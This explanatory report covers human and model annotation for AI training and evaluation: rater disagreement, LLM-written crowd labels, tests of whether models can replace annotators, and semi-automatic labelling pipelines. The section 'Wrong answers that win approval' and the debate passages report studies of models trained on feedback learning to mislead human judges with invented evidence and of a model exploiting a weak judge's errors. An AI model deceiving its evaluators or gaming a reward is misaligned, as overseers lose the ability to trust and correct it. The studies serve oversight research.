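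Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed a way to find such differences and applied it to DICES. For any group of raters, they divide agreement inside the group by agreement between the group and everyone else:

$$\text{Group association} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with people outside it}}$$

Suppose women agree with each other at an alpha of 0.30 and with men at 0.20. The ratio is 1.5, which suggests that women share a view that men don't. If both figures were 0.20, the ratio would be 1, and raters would still disagree a lot, but gender wouldn't explain it. To check whether a ratio could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the raters' demographic details many times and count how often a random group produces a ratio as extreme as the real one.

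How raters are grouped can determine whether differences between them show up. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety ratings hardly differed by ethnicity or gender alone, but differed between groups defined by both. Testing ethnicity and gender only separately would have missed those differences. However, dividing the 104 DICES raters by both ethnicity and gender leaves about ten people per group, and anyone who tests many groups this small will find some differences by chance.

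Which group appears to agree most also depends on the measure. Using Krippendorff's alpha, Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino raters agreed with one another significantly more than other ethnic groups did. Using two measures that don't correct for chance in the same way, they found this of white raters instead. A claim that a group has a distinct view of safety therefore needs to hold up under more than one measure.

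### Asking the public for rules

Finding a real difference doesn't settle what the chatbot should do. One option is to let the public help write the rules. For their 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, Claude's developer Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults how a chatbot should behave. They chose participants to resemble the US population in age, gender, income and region.

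The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software sorted people into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and the organisers favoured statements that had strong support in both. Polis scores each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of support. A statement accepted by 90% of one group and 20% of the other scores about 0.18, while one accepted by 60% of each scores 0.36.

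The organisers turned the winning statements into a constitution and used it to train a small model. They trained another on a constitution written by Anthropic's staff. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public's placed more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in tests than the other model and did about as well in language and maths.

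The public's control was still limited. Staff removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and reworded the rest for training. Selecting statements by consensus also excluded the most contested questions, such as whether a chatbot should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, leaving those to the developers or the training text.

### "Human" labels written by a model

All of this assumes that the labels come from people. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had used crowdsourcing to collect written answers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed answers written by language models. The true number is probably higher, because the most experienced researchers reported such answers more often and some of the others may have missed them. Nine people admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

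The share of crowd workers who use models is uncertain. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% relied on them to produce text. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of participants on Prolific said that they used them for open-ended questions. Their similarity doesn't show that use has held steady, because only the second figure is self-reported. A program can also complete a whole survey by itself, and a 2025 study by Westwood found that machine-written answers can pass the standard quality checks.

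The usual checks are meant to catch careless people, so they miss workers who use a language model, which reads every word, gets the hidden test items right and answers repeats consistently. To detect AI use, researchers mostly rely on a machine-like writing style or very fast work (28 of the 44 mentioned each), but a one-click label has no style to examine. Among the 31 who had taken precautions, about two thirds warned workers not to use AI and a third disabled copying and pasting, but a worker can get round both.

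Machine-written labels do the most damage in a reference set. If the shop tests a judge model against "human" labels that a similar model wrote, agreement will be high but won't measure how well the judge matches what people think. For the few hundred labels that everything else depends on, annotators whom the team knows and can watch at work are worth several times the price.

### Time, training and the move to professionals

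Good annotators will also produce poor labels if they have to rush or guess at the standard. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, which the union ran with TechEquity, an advocacy group. The workers' median pay was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. The survey recorded workers' opinions and didn't measure their accuracy. But a rushed annotator falls back on whatever is quick to notice, such as length, tidy formatting or a confident tone, and a model trained on those labels will learn to produce those features.

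Demand has moved towards people with specialist knowledge. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reported that one subsidiary of the data company Scale AI offered experts in fields such as biology $30 to $50 an hour, while another paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours. By October 2026, rates for professionals such as lawyers, bankers and programmers had reached $150 an hour, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

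Using expert annotators makes sense now that models can do most of the simple labelling. A lawyer can spot a false legal claim that a crowd worker would miss. But a lawyer given a vague rubric and five minutes per answer will also miss errors. Like any other annotator, a lawyer can also paste the question into a chatbot.

### Wrong answers that win approval

Some work is too long or too difficult for the available people to judge in the time they have. If their approval becomes the training target, a model may learn to produce answers that only look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences through a reward model.

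In their main task, Wen and colleagues used reward models built from human judgements to train a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They then gave 35 people access to the story and three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was correct. They paid $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. After training, people approved more of the model's answers, although the model was hardly more accurate. They accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. With a second reward model, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model had learned to invent evidence and quote the story selectively. In a programming task, where people had ten minutes, acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points.

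These results became widely known, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they seem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the model received only a short piece of each story, usually too little to answer the question, and the reward model received none of it. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead. When they repaired one of the story experiments, training made the model more accurate. The original team replied that they had withheld the story deliberately, to imitate judges who have no time to read it.

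Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on people, so the finding that people accepted more of these wrong answers still stands. The experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not how often normal training has this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which training on feedback raised the share of responses with a top satisfaction rating to above 80% and made misleading language more common.

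### Helping people to judge

One remedy is to give people an AI assistant, but what the assistant shows them matters a great deal. Jain and colleagues built a model that searches the web and rates the accuracy of a sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that gave the same verdict. The model was more accurate than people overall. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict from people was right 71.3% of the time. They therefore gave those sentences to people and left the rest to the model.

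| Who rated the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| Model alone | 87.7% |
| Model, with people rating its 280 least confident cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the model's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Showing people only the evidence helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's verdict, with its reasoning or confidence, did not help. People followed the verdict too readily and did worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

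The gains are fragile. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they report results on, and some of the people in the last row had already practised in earlier rounds. Once the raters had more experience, their unaided accuracy on individual ratings rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate.

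Researching a model's answers online can also make people more confident in them, even when they are wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found this in *Confirmation bias*, after telling participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and asking them to assess its answers. In a separate study of 192 people, reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

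In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people on little-known scientific topics, such as "mirror life". They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned, possibly wrong answer made no significant difference. Groups with weighted votes did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

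Debate thus corrected some false beliefs, but guessing between the two answers would have been right 50% of the time, so labels that are right 58% of the time are weak training data. Replacing the people with weaker models gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance.

Debate can still be useful in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model working on maths problems quickly learned to exploit the errors of a weaker judge model, and adding a critic to argue against it largely prevented this. The experiment involved no people, and an unconstrained critic could also learn to exploit the judge. Debate may also become less effective as systems get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate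 did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

A team can test whether its annotators can judge answers, with or without help, by giving them answers it has already checked. The shop could collect 50 correct statements about load limits and 50 wrong ones, all in the chatbot's usual confident style. If the annotators approve the wrong ones about as often as the right ones, their labels can't show whether a shelf is safe, and hiring more annotators or paying them more won't change that. Recchia and colleagues add that people with an aid should also do better than someone who accepts whatever the model says. If they don't, the shop should stop asking them about load limits and compare the chatbot's figures with the manufacturer's.

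## Testing whether a model can replace human annotators

Suppose the furniture shop has good instructions and annotators who can apply them, and now wants a language model to label the next 20,000 chatbot replies. To test the model, the shop can take replies that three people have already labelled, treat the majority label as correct and count how often the model matches it. The shop also needs to know how a person would score on the same test. Without that, it can't decide whether a model that matches 78% of the time is good enough to replace its annotators.

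If annotators mark replies as acceptable or unacceptable with 80% accuracy, and their mistakes are independent, one annotator will match the majority of three others only 74% of the time. A model that matches the majority 78% of the time would then be better than another annotator. If the annotators are 95% accurate, one will match the majority of three others 94% of the time, and a model that does so 78% of the time would be far worse.

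The three annotators' own scores are no use as a benchmark, because each person's vote helps decide the majority label they are scored against. If each annotator were 80% accurate, they would match the majority label 84% of the time, ten percentage points more than an equally accurate outsider.

### Leaving one annotator out

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tests whether a model can replace human annotators by removing one annotator at a time. For each item, it compares how well the model's label and the removed annotator's label match those of the remaining annotators. The closer match gets a point, and both get one if they tie. The test repeats this for every annotator, and the model qualifies as a replacement if it wins against at least half of them. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

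The model can win even if it scores slightly lower, because its labels are much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues allow a shortfall of up to 10 points per 100 items against crowd workers, 15 against trained annotators and 20 against experts, but a statistical test must show that the true shortfall is below the limit. Suppose the shop removes one crowd worker and compares labels on 100 replies. The two tie on 70, the worker does better on 18 and the model on 12, which gives the worker 88 points and the model 82. The model's shortfall of 6 is within the limit, but with so few replies the true shortfall could easily be more than 10, so the model doesn't win.

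Setting the margin by price gives the model the largest allowance against experts, whose judgement is usually the hardest to replace. A model that "wins" against an expert may still be clearly worse. A team that cares more about quality than cost should choose a smaller margin.

In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of how language models work internally, human annotators agreed with one another on 58 items at only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between pairs of annotators and, like alpha, corrects for chance. The model's average agreement with them was 0.44, and it did better than the humans in all three comparisons. Its score would have looked poor without the human figure.

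The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is hard to meet. Crowd workers often stop after a few, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, 11 didn't meet the requirements.

### Swapping one label in three

Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test for such data. It needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who supplied them. The idea is to put the model's labels among the human ones and see whether agreement suffers:

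1. Draw items at random from the labelled set until there are as many as in the original set. Some items will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Copy these three labels and replace one of them, chosen at random, with the model's label.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels, $R_h$, and for the mixed labels, $R_m$.
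5. Take the gap between them and add a margin:

$$\Delta_{\text{adj}} = (R_m - R_h) + 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

6. Repeat all this several hundred times, put the results in order and find the value 5% of the way up from the lowest. The model passes if that value is positive.

Since $1 - R_h$ is the disagreement among people, the margin lets the mixed labels disagree up to 10% more than the human labels. The repeated draws show how much the result depends on which items and labels happened to be in the set. To pass, the model must stay within the margin in about 95% of the draws, so a small or noisy set makes passing harder.

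Omar and colleagues chose the margin of 0.1 by running simulations in which they knew the right labels and controlled how often the people and the model got them wrong. With 200 items, 98% of the models that made fewer errors than the people passed the test, as did about 1% of those that made more. If a team collects more than three labels per item, the margin shrinks in proportion, because replacing one label in ten changes alpha less than replacing one in three.

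Three cases from their experiments show how the margin and the last step work:

| Task and model | People only | One label swapped | Margin | Gap plus margin | Value at 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting irony, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 | +0.07 | +0.01 | Pass |
| Rating summaries, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.04 | +0.02 | −0.02 | Fail |
| Rating image captions, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.013 | −0.007 | −0.01 | Fail |

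Agreement falls by 0.02 for both summaries and captions, but the fall is more serious for captions. Disagreement about summaries rises from 0.40 to 0.42, an increase of 5%. For captions, it rises from 0.13 to 0.15, an increase of about 15%, which is over the limit.

The model fails on summaries even though the drop is within the margin, because the drop was too large in more than 5% of the draws. The 300 items weren't enough to rule out that the model is worse than a person, but they don't show that it is, and a larger set could change the verdict.

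### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each dataset. Not every model can handle every kind of input, so they tested 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which has the model reason step by step, 71 pairs (35%) passed. In 49 of those, replacing an annotator's label with the model's raised agreement, so the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other.

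When each model used the prompt that worked best for it on each dataset, 95 pairs (47%) passed. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the test limits false passes to about 5% only if the team fixes the model and prompt before seeing the test items. Trying up to five prompts gives a poor model up to five chances to pass by luck. A fairer figure may be the 83 pairs (41%) that passed under one fixed method, a majority vote over three prompts.

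The shop should therefore choose its prompt on one set of replies and run the test on another. The test result also applies only to that prompt and model. In experiments on business texts, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that choices such as the model or the wording of the prompt could shift the results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

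About 100 items are often enough. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110, and in the simulations, 88% of the models that were better than people passed with 100. Tasks with only two labels need more items, because chance agreement is high and differences are harder to detect. Even with 200 items, only 82% of the models that were better than people passed on such tasks. Because the shop labels replies as either acceptable or unacceptable, it should plan on at least 200 replies with three human labels each.

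The test itself could be checked on CIFAR-10H, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and ships, because the right answers are known. People were right 94% of the time on average. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine were at least that accurate, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works on easy factual questions, but nobody can run the same check on irony or rudeness, where human judgement sets the standard.

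On such tasks, the choice of test can decide whether a model passes. Omar and colleagues ran both tests wherever the data allowed and got the same result in 68 of 94 cases. On irony, nine models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. On the DICES safety ratings, four models passed the AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. Without known answers, there is no way to tell which test was right.

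### What separates the passes from the failures

The task mattered more than the model or the prompt. All 11 models passed on one dataset, and on four others every model failed:

| Task | People only | One label swapped, range across models | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating implied by a restaurant review | 0.72 | 0.77 to 0.79 | All |
| Persuasiveness of an argument | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.18 | None |
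| Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.50 | None |
| Quality of an image caption | 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.85 | None |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.61 | None |

The failures include the cases with the lowest and the highest human agreement in the table, so how well people agree doesn't explain the pattern. A model that labelled at random, but used each label about as often as people do, would bring alpha down to about a third of the human figure, because only one of the three pairs in each mixed set is a human pair. That is 0.10 for persuasiveness and 0.30 for loneliness, and several models scored no better.

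The best models came much closer on captions and hate speech. On captions, they narrowly missed a very strict standard, set by experts who almost always agreed. On hate speech, the best score with any prompt was 0.51, against 0.53 for people. That difference is within the margin, so a model might have passed with a larger set.

Part of the explanation may be whether the standard for the labels is public. Millions of web pages pair a review with a star rating, so a model can learn what four stars usually means. The review dataset has also been public since 2022, and some models may have trained on it. Loneliness in writing has no common scale that separates level three from level four. The three people who labelled the loneliness dataset agreed closely on where the levels lay, but a model had to guess. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt improved the scores of all 11 models on this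 task, and raised GPT-5.6 Terra's from 0.32 to 0.59. None reached the human level, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the gap.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found much better results when people and models had the same information. The three researchers labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies using written rules, without discussing difficult cases, and 13 models used the same rules. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. Models also tended to disagree on the same texts as people. Clarifying a vague set of rules raised agreement among people and between people and models.

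The questions were yes-or-no, and the researchers' own labels served as the human standard, so the result may not hold for finer scales or other annotators. But it suggests that a model may fail because the shop's annotators settled dozens of borderline cases in conversation and nobody wrote the decisions down. After a failure, the shop should check for such decisions, add them to the instructions and test again on new replies.

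A model can also pass on one question and fail on another about the same item. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, which used older models such as GPT-4o, every model able to read images passed on questions about the colour of skin lesions but struggled with questions about asymmetry and irregular borders. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, cites a comparison of five judge models with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A shop that wants a model to label replies for tone, accuracy and delivery promises therefore needs to test it on each of the three separately.

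### What a pass can hide

The test compares a model with the available annotators, so a pass means little if those annotators barely agree. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs were below that. Imamovic and colleagues likewise found that agreement on their TED talk labels was too low to train a classifier, whether students or models did the labelling. When agreement is this low, the team should fix the task before considering whether a model can replace the annotators.

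A model can also pass the test without reflecting the views of a minority of annotators. In simulations where a larger and a smaller group of annotators held different opinions, models that followed the larger group usually passed. When the larger group dominated, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer errors than people. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group. On DICES, four models passed with all annotators together, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. They failed narrowly, which could be chance with 13 groups, so the result is a reason to collect more labels from Latinx annotators but doesn't prove that the models misjudge their views.

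If the aim is to learn what a group thinks on average, a model may be more useful for predicting that average than for adding one more label. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the views of at least 50 members of each group. For women's views, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five labels from women.

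A model can match so few annotators because their labels give only a very rough measure of a percentage. If 40% of the shop's customers would find a reply rude, the average of four customers' answers is typically off by about 24 percentage points, so a model that comes that close matches them. Amin and colleagues still see a need for people when a group is small or rarely appears in training data, and when people's participation matters in itself.

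Finally, the test can't detect mistakes that people and the model share, such as accepting delivery promises that the instructions never mention. It can even penalise a model for being right. When Omar and colleagues simulated people who tended to choose the same wrong label, and a better model that didn't, the model's chance of passing fell to 91%.

### Labels that are true but unsupported

Wang and Song (2026) report one such shared mistake in *When the Text Is Silent*. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave some of them the names of 995 celebrities. Three models then labelled each person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text, with "cannot determine" as an option. When the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for instance by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, all three models followed the text.

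Some texts contained none of this information and mentioned only, for example, that the person had joined a choir. GPT-5.6 Luna often labelled these texts with facts about the celebrity. It gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than when the same text used an invented name, and the celebrity's age group 14.9 points more often. Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so a check against an encyclopedia would have confirmed them. Human annotators who recognise the name may make the same mistake. A random sample of 100 texts will contain few such cases.

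Adding the offer of a bonus for every specific label to the instructions raised the rate of these errors by 12.4 points, and adding a warning that the project would remove inaccurate annotators raised it by 8.7. Adding a sentence pointing out that the person might only share a celebrity's name eliminated the errors, as did hiding the name, but both changes affected the labelling of gender. A team can look for the problem by adding items to the test set that don't contain the answer. For example, the shop could include complaints with no mention of which product was damaged and check that the model marks the product as unknown.

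### Unstable labels for hate speech in Bangla

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* describes a case where the models' labels were unreliable. The researchers collected 5,000 social media comments in Bangla and had 17 models sort them into categories such as harassment, violence and not hateful. The prompt gave the model an identity, such as a female or male annotator. Changing only this identity often changed the label, and so did small changes to the instructions. Larger models weren't reliably better than small ones.

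Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, are now old. A prompt that assigns an identity can also be read as a request to answer from that point of view, so a changed label isn't always a fault. And the study scored the models against a single set of correct labels on a task where people also struggle to agree, so it doesn't show how well another person would have done. Still, counting how many labels change when you alter a detail that shouldn't matter is a cheap check that needs no human labels.

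### When to keep people regardless of the test

Camuffo and colleagues list five situations in which researchers should avoid model labels or treat them only as advice:

- The labels feed into serious decisions about individuals, such as hiring or diagnosis.
- The material is culturally sensitive.
- The task needs expertise that the model's training data can't have covered, such as knowledge of a company's private documents.
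- Experts disagree about what the concept means, and their disagreement is informative.
- Errors would cost more than the model saves.

Two of these are predictions that the model will do badly, and a test can check them. A model might label culturally sensitive material well, or handle private documents once the team puts the relevant background in the prompt. The other three don't depend on whether the model agrees with people. A job applicant is entitled to a decision that somebody answers for, even if a model would have made the same one. When experts disagree for good reasons, a single model label hides the disagreement even if it matches the majority.

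Serious errors need separate treatment because agreement measures how often labels differ, not how much harm each difference does. Confusing "delivery" with "other" does the shop little harm, but filing a message about a collapsed bookcase under "damage" and leaving it for a week could lead to an injury. If the model passes the test, the shop could let it sort the ordinary messages and have a person read every message that mentions something falling, breaking or hurting someone.

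## Labelling a large dataset from a small number of human labels

Most teams use both people and a model. The furniture shop may have 20,000 messages to sort and enough money for 500 human labels, so it needs to make the most of them. Depending on how it does this, people may contribute labels, rules or corrections.

### Choosing which examples people label

In *active learning*, an algorithm picks the examples that people label. The shop trains a small classifier on, say, 30 labelled messages and runs it on the rest. A human label would add little if the classifier gives a message a 97% chance of being about a refund, but it would help more with "the table came a week late and it's scratched", which the classifier rates as 50% delivery and 45% damage. People label the 50 messages with the least certain predictions, the shop retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats.

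People still supply every label, and they get the hardest cases. The method works badly at first because a classifier trained on very few labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly, a problem *DALL* calls a cold start. The method can also use up labels on messages the classifier is unsure about only because they are garbled. Because the chosen messages are harder than average, the shop needs a separate random sample to measure accuracy.

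*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of choosing 500 TikTok comments for a classifier that detects hostility to immigrants. None reliably beat choosing at random. On a scale where 1 is perfect, choosing the comments the classifier was least certain about scored an average of 0.658 over the rounds of labelling, and random choice scored 0.647.

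This is probably because a language model had already removed comments that weren't about immigration. A second model classified 22% of the remaining comments as hostile, equal to about 2% of the original 278,000. Without the filter, only about one in 50 randomly picked comments would have been hostile, and active learning would have helped more.

### Writing rules instead of labels

People can also write *labelling functions*, rules of thumb that a program applies to every example. One might label a message "refund" if it contains "money back", and another "damage" if it contains "scratched". A rule that doesn't apply gives no label. The rules often conflict, so software estimates how reliable each one is and weights its labels accordingly.

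The software can do this without any correct labels, by looking at how often the rules agree. Suppose three rules each decide whether a message is a complaint, and their mistakes are independent. If rule $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, let $a_i = 2p_i - 1$. For two rules that agree on a share $s_{ij}$ of messages, let $c_{ij} = 2s_{ij} - 1$. Then $c_{ij} = a_i a_j$, and so

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

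If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of messages, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the values of $c$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then $a_1$ is 0.8, so rule 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rule 2 and 70% for rule 3.

The estimate goes wrong when rules share a mistake. Two rules that look for the word "late" will both mislabel "I'm writing late at night to say thank you", and the software will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Rules also miss meaning that doesn't depend on particular words, as in "Great, another week of eating on the floor."

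Writing labelling rules normally takes programming skill. The *DALL* system lets people specify them without code and has a language model suggest improvements. It then uses active learning to pick texts on which the rules disagree, so that people can correct individual labels. In tests, it was at least as accurate as three alternatives and took much less time, but one of the alternatives was labelling with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old.

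### From drawing outlines to checking them

In *self-training*, a model labels new examples itself and then learns from the labels it is most confident about. People label only the starting set. When the model is confident but wrong, it learns its own mistakes. Meta's Segment Anything project started from human labels and let its model do more and more of the labelling, but later versions added a check on the model's output.

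The task is to outline objects in photographs. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, describe three stages:

1. Annotators clicked on an object, the model drew an outline, and the annotators corrected it. As the researchers retrained the model, the time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14. This produced 4.3 million outlines.
2. The model filled in the outlines it was confident about, and annotators added the objects it had missed. These were harder, so the time went back up to 34 seconds. This produced another 5.9 million.
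3. The model outlined everything in 11 million images by itself. This produced 1.1 billion outlines, about 99% of the total.

For video, *SAM 2* (2024) describes keeping the automatic outlines that were satisfactory and giving annotators a sample of the others to fix.

The next version also had to outline everything in a picture that matched a phrase such as "striped cat", and nothing else. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) splits the labelling into separate jobs. A model proposes phrases and draws outlines. One check accepts or rejects each outline, and a second tests whether the model missed any objects. People then correct whatever fails the second check.

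At first people did all the checking. Their decisions to accept or reject then became training data for two checking models, which took over most of it. Carion and colleagues timed the human work in four arrangements, using phrases about food and drink that were new to the models:

| Arrangement | Object in picture | Object not in picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw every outline | 236 seconds | 71 seconds | 90 seconds |
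| People start from the model's outlines | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People check, then correct | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| Models check, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Giving people the model's outlines saved almost no time by itself. Most of the time saved came from quickly confirming that an object was absent, which mattered because 88.5% of the phrases named something that wasn't in the picture. In the last arrangement, people spent about three quarters of their time on the few pictures that contained the object.

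The checking models were right about the quality of an outline 77.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for a person. They were right about missing objects 81.1% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a person. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of the other human checkers.

To find out how much the checks matter, Carion and colleagues trained their model on food and drink pictures with three kinds of labels. The model's own unchecked labels, as in ordinary self-training, improved results a little. Labels that passed the checking models did far better and eventually caught up with labels that people had checked and corrected, but only when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of human-checked data on other subjects. Without that data, the human-checked food labels stayed clearly ahead. So the process needed no new human labels for a new subject, but it relied on millions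 of earlier human decisions.

The latest version, Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), mainly improves speed on video. Specialist fields still need experts. *SurgSLOT* (2025) describes a similar process for surgical videos. One annotator outlined 26 instruments a minute with the model's help and three without it, and a senior surgeon reviewed the results.

### Human and model labels for the same classifier

Hakimi and colleagues wanted a small, cheap classifier that could distinguish hostility to immigrants from criticism of immigration policy in German comments on the TikTok accounts of six political parties. When they asked annotators whether a comment was anti-immigrant, the annotators barely agreed with each other. So they instead asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. They counted a comment as hostile if both answers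 were yes.

Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments by answering two questions about each. One person labelled each of the 3,800 comments used for training. Three or six people labelled each of the 1,200 used for testing, and the majority view became the reference label. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download, answered the same questions about the 3,800 training comments and about a larger set of 24,774. The researchers then trained four encoders, small language models suited to classification, on each set of labels.

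The scores below are macro-F1, the average of one score for hostile comments and one for the rest. Each of those two scores combines how often the classifier is right when it assigns a comment to the group with the share of the group's comments it finds.

| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | **0.740** | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
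| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | **0.771** | **0.759** | **0.752** |
| 3,800 Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| 24,774 Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

When trained on 3,800 labels from each source, three encoders did about as well with GPT-5.2's labels as with human labels, and the fourth did better. All four did worse with Qwen3.5's labels than with human labels. With 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, three encoders scored 0.024 to 0.045 higher than with the human labels. The human labels still gave better results on german-bert, which did worse with 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels than with 3,800.

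The models may have succeeded partly because they labelled more consistently than people did. In the main round, one annotator labelled 37% of comments hostile and another 16%, and each human training label reflected one person's threshold. Collecting three labels per comment would have made the human training set stronger but tripled its price.

Classifiers trained on human labels wrongly flagged 2.13 comments for every hostile comment they missed. The ratio was similar, at 2.15, for classifiers trained on the larger set labelled by GPT-5.2, but higher, at 3.23, for those trained on the larger set labelled by Qwen3.5.

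However, classifiers trained on model labels were more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels had confidence above 90% in 2–14% of their mistakes, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2 labels and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5 labels. A moderation team that has people review only the uncertain cases would therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes if its classifier were trained on model labels.

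On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 used the hostile label 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 used it 55 points more often. This hardly affected the overall scores because few comments were about border control.

### What model labels save

Hakimi and colleagues calculate that the 3,800 human labels cost $316 and GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool cost $28, so they report that the model's labels cost about a tenth as much. But they divided the cost of the human study evenly among 5,000 comments, and each test comment needed at least three labels while each training comment needed only one. Dividing the cost of the main round by the number of labels instead gives about $165 for the 3,800, so the model's labels cost about a sixth as much.

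The project also needs the human test labels either way:

| Item | People label the training data | GPT-5.2 labels the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out irrelevant comments | $6 | $6 |
| Training labels | $165 | $28 |
| Human labels for testing, with pilots | $251 | $251 |
| Total | $422 | $285 |

The total falls by about a third, while the researchers get six times as many training labels and, on most encoders, a better classifier. Neither total includes the time they spend writing and revising the instructions.

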